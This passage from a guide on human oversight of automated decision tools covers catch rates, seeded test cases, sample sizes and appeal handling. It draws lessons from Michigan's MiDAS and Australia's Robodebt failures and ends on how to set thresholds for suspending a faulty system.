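7. If an appeal succeeds, the insurer tells the hospital or nursing home the same day and repays anything the patient has spent. The technical monitor then looks for other patients whom the insurer refused for the same reason, and a clinician reopens their cases.
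8. Every three months, clinicians from outside the insurer re-examine a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. The insurer publishes the share they would have approved next to its appeal and overturn rates.

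## Testing whether the arrangement works

In survey results cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% reported no oversight. These answers don't show whether the checking works, because an organisation could give them in good faith even if its reviewers confirm every output without examining it.

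Outside audits seldom show whether an oversight arrangement works. Ugale (2026) argues in *Bias in the Loop* that audits of AI used against fraud should examine how staff act on its output as well as whether the model is accurate. Recent public audits have had other aims. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, examined how the federal tax agency uses AI and how good its inventory of AI systems is. Ontario's auditor general assessed how the province approves and monitors its staff's use of AI (AOLE, *Auditor General's Report on Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The best tests of reviewers are still experiments with planted errors, such as the trial of nurses checking medicines, so a deployer has to run its own.

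### Seven measures and their limits

| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on seeded cases | Whether reviewers find the kinds of error that someone planted | Whether they find kinds that nobody thought to plant |
| Override rate | A sudden change in the system or in reviewers' habits | Whether a low rate means a good system or an inattentive reviewer |
| Time per case | That a review was too short to be real | That a reviewer with the file open was reading it |
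| Disagreement between reviewers who judge the same case separately | Vague criteria, or files that leave the answer open | Which reviewer is right, or what both of them miss |
| Appeal rate by group | Which groups seldom appeal | Whether those groups suffer few errors or don't know they can appeal |
| Overturn rate | Faults that recur among appealed decisions | The error rate among decisions that nobody appeals |
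| Time to remedy | How long people live with an error before someone puts it right | Anything about people whose errors nobody found |

Several of these figures can improve while oversight gets worse. If two of the hospital's specialists separately read all 17,300 routine letters, they disagree about 766, or 4.4%. If one of them stops reading and approves everything, they disagree about only 462, and if both do this, they never disagree. A manager might mistake this fall for growing consistency.

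The override rate is easier to interpret alongside the catch rate. A low override rate with a high catch rate suggests that the system makes few errors. If both are low, the reviewers are probably approving whatever they see.

A deployer can also lower its overturn rate without making better decisions, by settling the strongest appeals before anyone rules on them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024), which examined four Australian government agencies, recommends giving senior managers quarterly figures on settlements and withdrawals as well as overturned decisions. It found that agencies learned especially little from the cases they settled.

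Organisations should measure time to remedy from the original decision until the person is in the position they should have been in. If a hospital measures only from the patient's appeal to the correction of its database, it will leave out most of the wait.

### How many seeded cases to plant

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, calls seeding "mystery shopping". Its draft guidance suggests that organisations repeatedly introduce misleading data or outputs and check whether reviewers detect them. The guidance sets no number, so each deployer has to work out how many to use.

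Suppose the hospital's technical monitor plants 100 letters about urgent patients, all wrongly labelled routine, and the specialist finds 60. The catch rate is 60%, but with another 100 letters the same specialist might have found 55 or 65. The standard error, which measures this variation, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 60%, so the true catch rate is probably between about 50% and 70%.

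The hospital also wants to know if the check gets worse. A fall from 60% to 45% would leave another 30 urgent patients a year in the ordinary queue. To detect it, the monitor compares two rounds of seeding, and each round needs *n* cases:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*p*₁ is the old catch rate and *p*₂ the new one. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. To detect a fall from 60% to 45%, the hospital needs about 170 cases per round. With only 100, it would notice the fall a little more than half the time. Detecting a fall to 30% takes only about 40 cases per round, while detecting a fall to 50% takes about 385.

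Reading 170 extra letters takes less than six hours, which is manageable. If four specialists share them, each reads about 42, and one who catches 25 of those could have a true catch rate anywhere from 45% to 73%. That range is too wide to rank the specialists, but the combined results are precise enough to judge the arrangement.

Seeding also makes errors more common. Over six months the routine pile contains about 100 real errors, or one letter in 87. Adding 170 planted ones raises that to one in 33, and specialists who keep finding errors may well look harder, so the measured catch rate is probably slightly higher than the true rate. Spreading the 170 over a year would reduce this effect, but the hospital could then compare rounds only once a year.

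Rereading a random sample of approved letters requires no planted errors, but it is much less precise. Finding about four missed patients in a 5% sample is consistent with roughly 20 to 200 in the whole pile, so the sample can't distinguish a good reviewer from a useless one. Rereading can also reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant, so there is reason to use both methods.

### Planting errors without harming anyone

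The monitor should never plant an error by changing a real patient's letter or label, because that patient will have to wait if the reviewer misses it. It is safer to use old letters whose outcomes the hospital knows, with every identifying detail replaced. The booking software must recognise these fictional patients and give them no appointments, since they could otherwise take early slots from ill people. The monitor should remove the planted cases at the end of each day and have a colleague confirm that none are left.

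If a specialist wants to phone the practice about a planted letter, the screen should show that the letter is a test, and the monitor can record that the specialist had doubts. If real letters are piling up, no more test letters should be planted until the backlog clears.

Planting cases involves deceiving staff, so the hospital should tell reviewers in advance that it does this, why, and who sees the results, without saying which cases are planted. Managers should see only the team's figures, so that reviewers don't become afraid to question the tool. Each specialist should privately see the errors they missed, preferably the same week, because this is also good training. The hospital can promise not to punish individual mistakes, but if a reviewer finds only two errors in 42, the monitor should be able to protect patients by taking that person off the rota until someone has found out why.

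Seeding doesn't suit every decision. A teacher would notice an essay by a student who isn't in the class, and nobody should invent a misconduct accusation against a real student. A college can instead have teachers mark old essays in a practice session. They will know it's a test, so the result shows how well they mark when they are trying, which may be better than how they usually mark.

### MiDAS: judges found the fault first

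Michigan launched MiDAS in October 2013 to detect fraud in unemployment benefits. The system sent claimants a questionnaire and could find fraud if they didn't return it or chose certain multiple-choice answers, according to the appeal judgment in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (FindLaw). Claimants then had 30 days to protest before the finding became final.

In April 2014 an administrative law judge threw out a finding against Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, and blamed "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". Kester had truthfully reported quitting his job, and the agency's representative conceded that there was no fraud. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes several similar rulings. That July, another judge wrote that MiDAS could not read the information it needed. In January 2015 a third found that MiDAS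 couldn't read a form the claimant had faxed.

Each of these claimants won. But MiDAS's inability to read faxes would have affected anyone who sent one, and the system kept making fraud findings without human review until August 2015, more than 15 months after Kester's case.

The agency's own staff also warned about the system. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, Stephen Geskey, who ran the agency's policy group, testified to having recommended against the system's fraud decision trees, advice that "went unheeded". The agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, testified to being unaware of any issues with MiDAS, but switched off its automated findings after staff reported that MiDAS was finding fraud too often. It is unclear whether Geskey advised Moffet-Massey, the previous director or both.

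A state audit published in February 2016 found that judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that reached them, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016). The backlog of appeals of all kinds had peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. When judges reject nine findings in ten and keep naming the same fault, that is enough to show that something is wrong, even without an exact error rate.

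The agency eventually re-examined the findings that nobody had challenged. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| Fraud findings, October 2013 to August 2015 | Cases | Share reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved through appeals | 4,955 | – |
| Not appealed, decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
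| Not appealed, referred by the computer to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Appeals had resolved only about 7% of the cases. According to the agency, most people whose fraud findings it reversed had been overpaid but had not meant to commit fraud.

The last row matters most for anyone relying on a human reviewer. Investigators had handled these cases, and the agency still reversed nearly half of the findings, so an investigator's involvement was clearly a poor guarantee that a finding was correct. The gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure how much investigators helped, because the computer may have referred different kinds of cases to them.

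The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding $20.8 million. The refunds did not undo other harm, including lost homes and bankruptcies. In January 2024, a court approved a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, who had waited almost nine years (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). In the separate federal case, the appeal court granted Geskey and Moffet-Massey immunity in 2023 without deciding whether the questionnaires and notices were unconstitutional.

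### Robodebt: 431 rulings and no change

Australia's Robodebt scheme had a simpler fault. It spread the income that employers had reported to the tax office evenly over the period and treated the average as what the person had earned each fortnight. A student might earn $13,000 in the first half of the year, then claim benefits in the second half and truthfully report no income. Averaging gives $500 for every fortnight of the year, so the student appears to have hidden earnings and to owe a debt.

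People who challenged these debts often won. Kyrou (2024) summarises the royal commission's findings in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*. Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal that heard first appeals questioned the use of averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114. In March 2017 one tribunal member, Professor Carney, held that the method was unlawful. The government's lawyers saw no grounds to challenge the ruling, but the department did not follow it in other cases or tell the tribunal about it. The scheme continued until June 2020.

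The tribunal didn't publish first-level decisions, so other people with the same kind of debt couldn't cite them. Only an appeal by the department would have made the issue public. In May 2018 an internal recommendation advised against one because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The head of the department was not told about the adverse rulings. The official who ran internal reviews admitted to never reading a 2017 ruling that the debts could not be legally enforced, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

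An appeal route can therefore help keep a faulty system in use. The people most likely to cause trouble for the organisation get their money back, while everyone else keeps paying, and the organisation can treat each appeal it loses as a one-off expense.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials bring significant tribunal cases to senior staff, and that the tribunal publish them. It also wanted the agency to stop pursuing a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows collection. Kyrou says the bill for a new tribunal would require the tribunal's president to publish significant decisions and tell ministers about systemic faults, but accepts that a department could still avoid some important rulings by settling cases.

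The new tribunal opened in October 2024. That month, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the Department of Social Services announced that it would review another group of debts using its own interpretation of the law rather than the one in an August tribunal ruling. Publishing a ruling makes it harder to ignore, but an organisation also needs its own rule for what it must do after losing an appeal.

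### What one successful appeal should set off

Whoever decides an appeal should record why the original decision was overturned as well as the new result. If a patient wins because the tool skipped the second page of a scanned letter, the same thing has probably happened to others, but there may be no fault to look for if the patient wins because a symptom appeared after the doctor wrote the letter.

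The technical monitor then looks for everyone the fault could have affected since it began, often with the last software update. If the tool has labelled 600 scanned letters as routine since March, a specialist can reread them in 30 hours at three minutes each.

The hospital should immediately move any urgent patients it finds and write to tell them what happened, rather than asking them to appeal. In Michigan, waiting for people to come forward would have left tens of thousands of false fraud findings in place. Patients already seen too late should get an explanation and whatever remedy is still possible.

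The system owner also reports the fault to the provider, with the software version, the dates, a few anonymised letters and the number of patients affected. Another hospital with the same tool may be losing second pages without knowing it, so the owner should ask whether the provider has told its other customers. In the EU, the AI Act may also require suspending the system and informing the authorities. Before the committee closes the matter, the monitor runs the misread letters through the corrected version and includes some similar ones in the next round of seeding.

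### Setting the suspension threshold in advance

The committee should set the threshold for stopping a system before the system goes into use. By the time it is doing harm, its owner usually has reasons to keep it running, such as a budget that depends on it or the embarrassment of admitting a mistake.

If nothing changes, the hospital should expect eight successful appeals a year, an average of two a quarter. Chance alone will produce four or more in about one of every seven quarters, and six or more in about one of every 60. The committee could order an investigation when a quarter's total reaches four and suspension when it reaches six.

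Those limits are too slow on their own. If the number of missed patients doubled, successful appeals would average four a quarter, but would reach six or more in only about one quarter in five. The committee could add a limit on the catch rate, for example by suspending the tool if a full round of seeding shows a rate below 45%.

The owner should act on some faults without waiting for a count. If a single appeal shows that the tool can't read second pages, the owner should stop using it for scanned letters that day. If nobody can tell which patients the fault affects, the owner should stop using the tool for everyone. Under this rule, as soon as the agency confirmed the fault, Michigan would have stopped automated findings against people who had faxed their forms, whatever the overturn rate.

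How low to set the limits depends on what happens when the system is off. The hospital's specialists would have to read all 20,000 letters, which would take four hours a day instead of 2.3, so a false alarm does little harm and the limits can be low. An agency that pays benefits has to keep making the payments, but it can suspend the accusations while the system is off.
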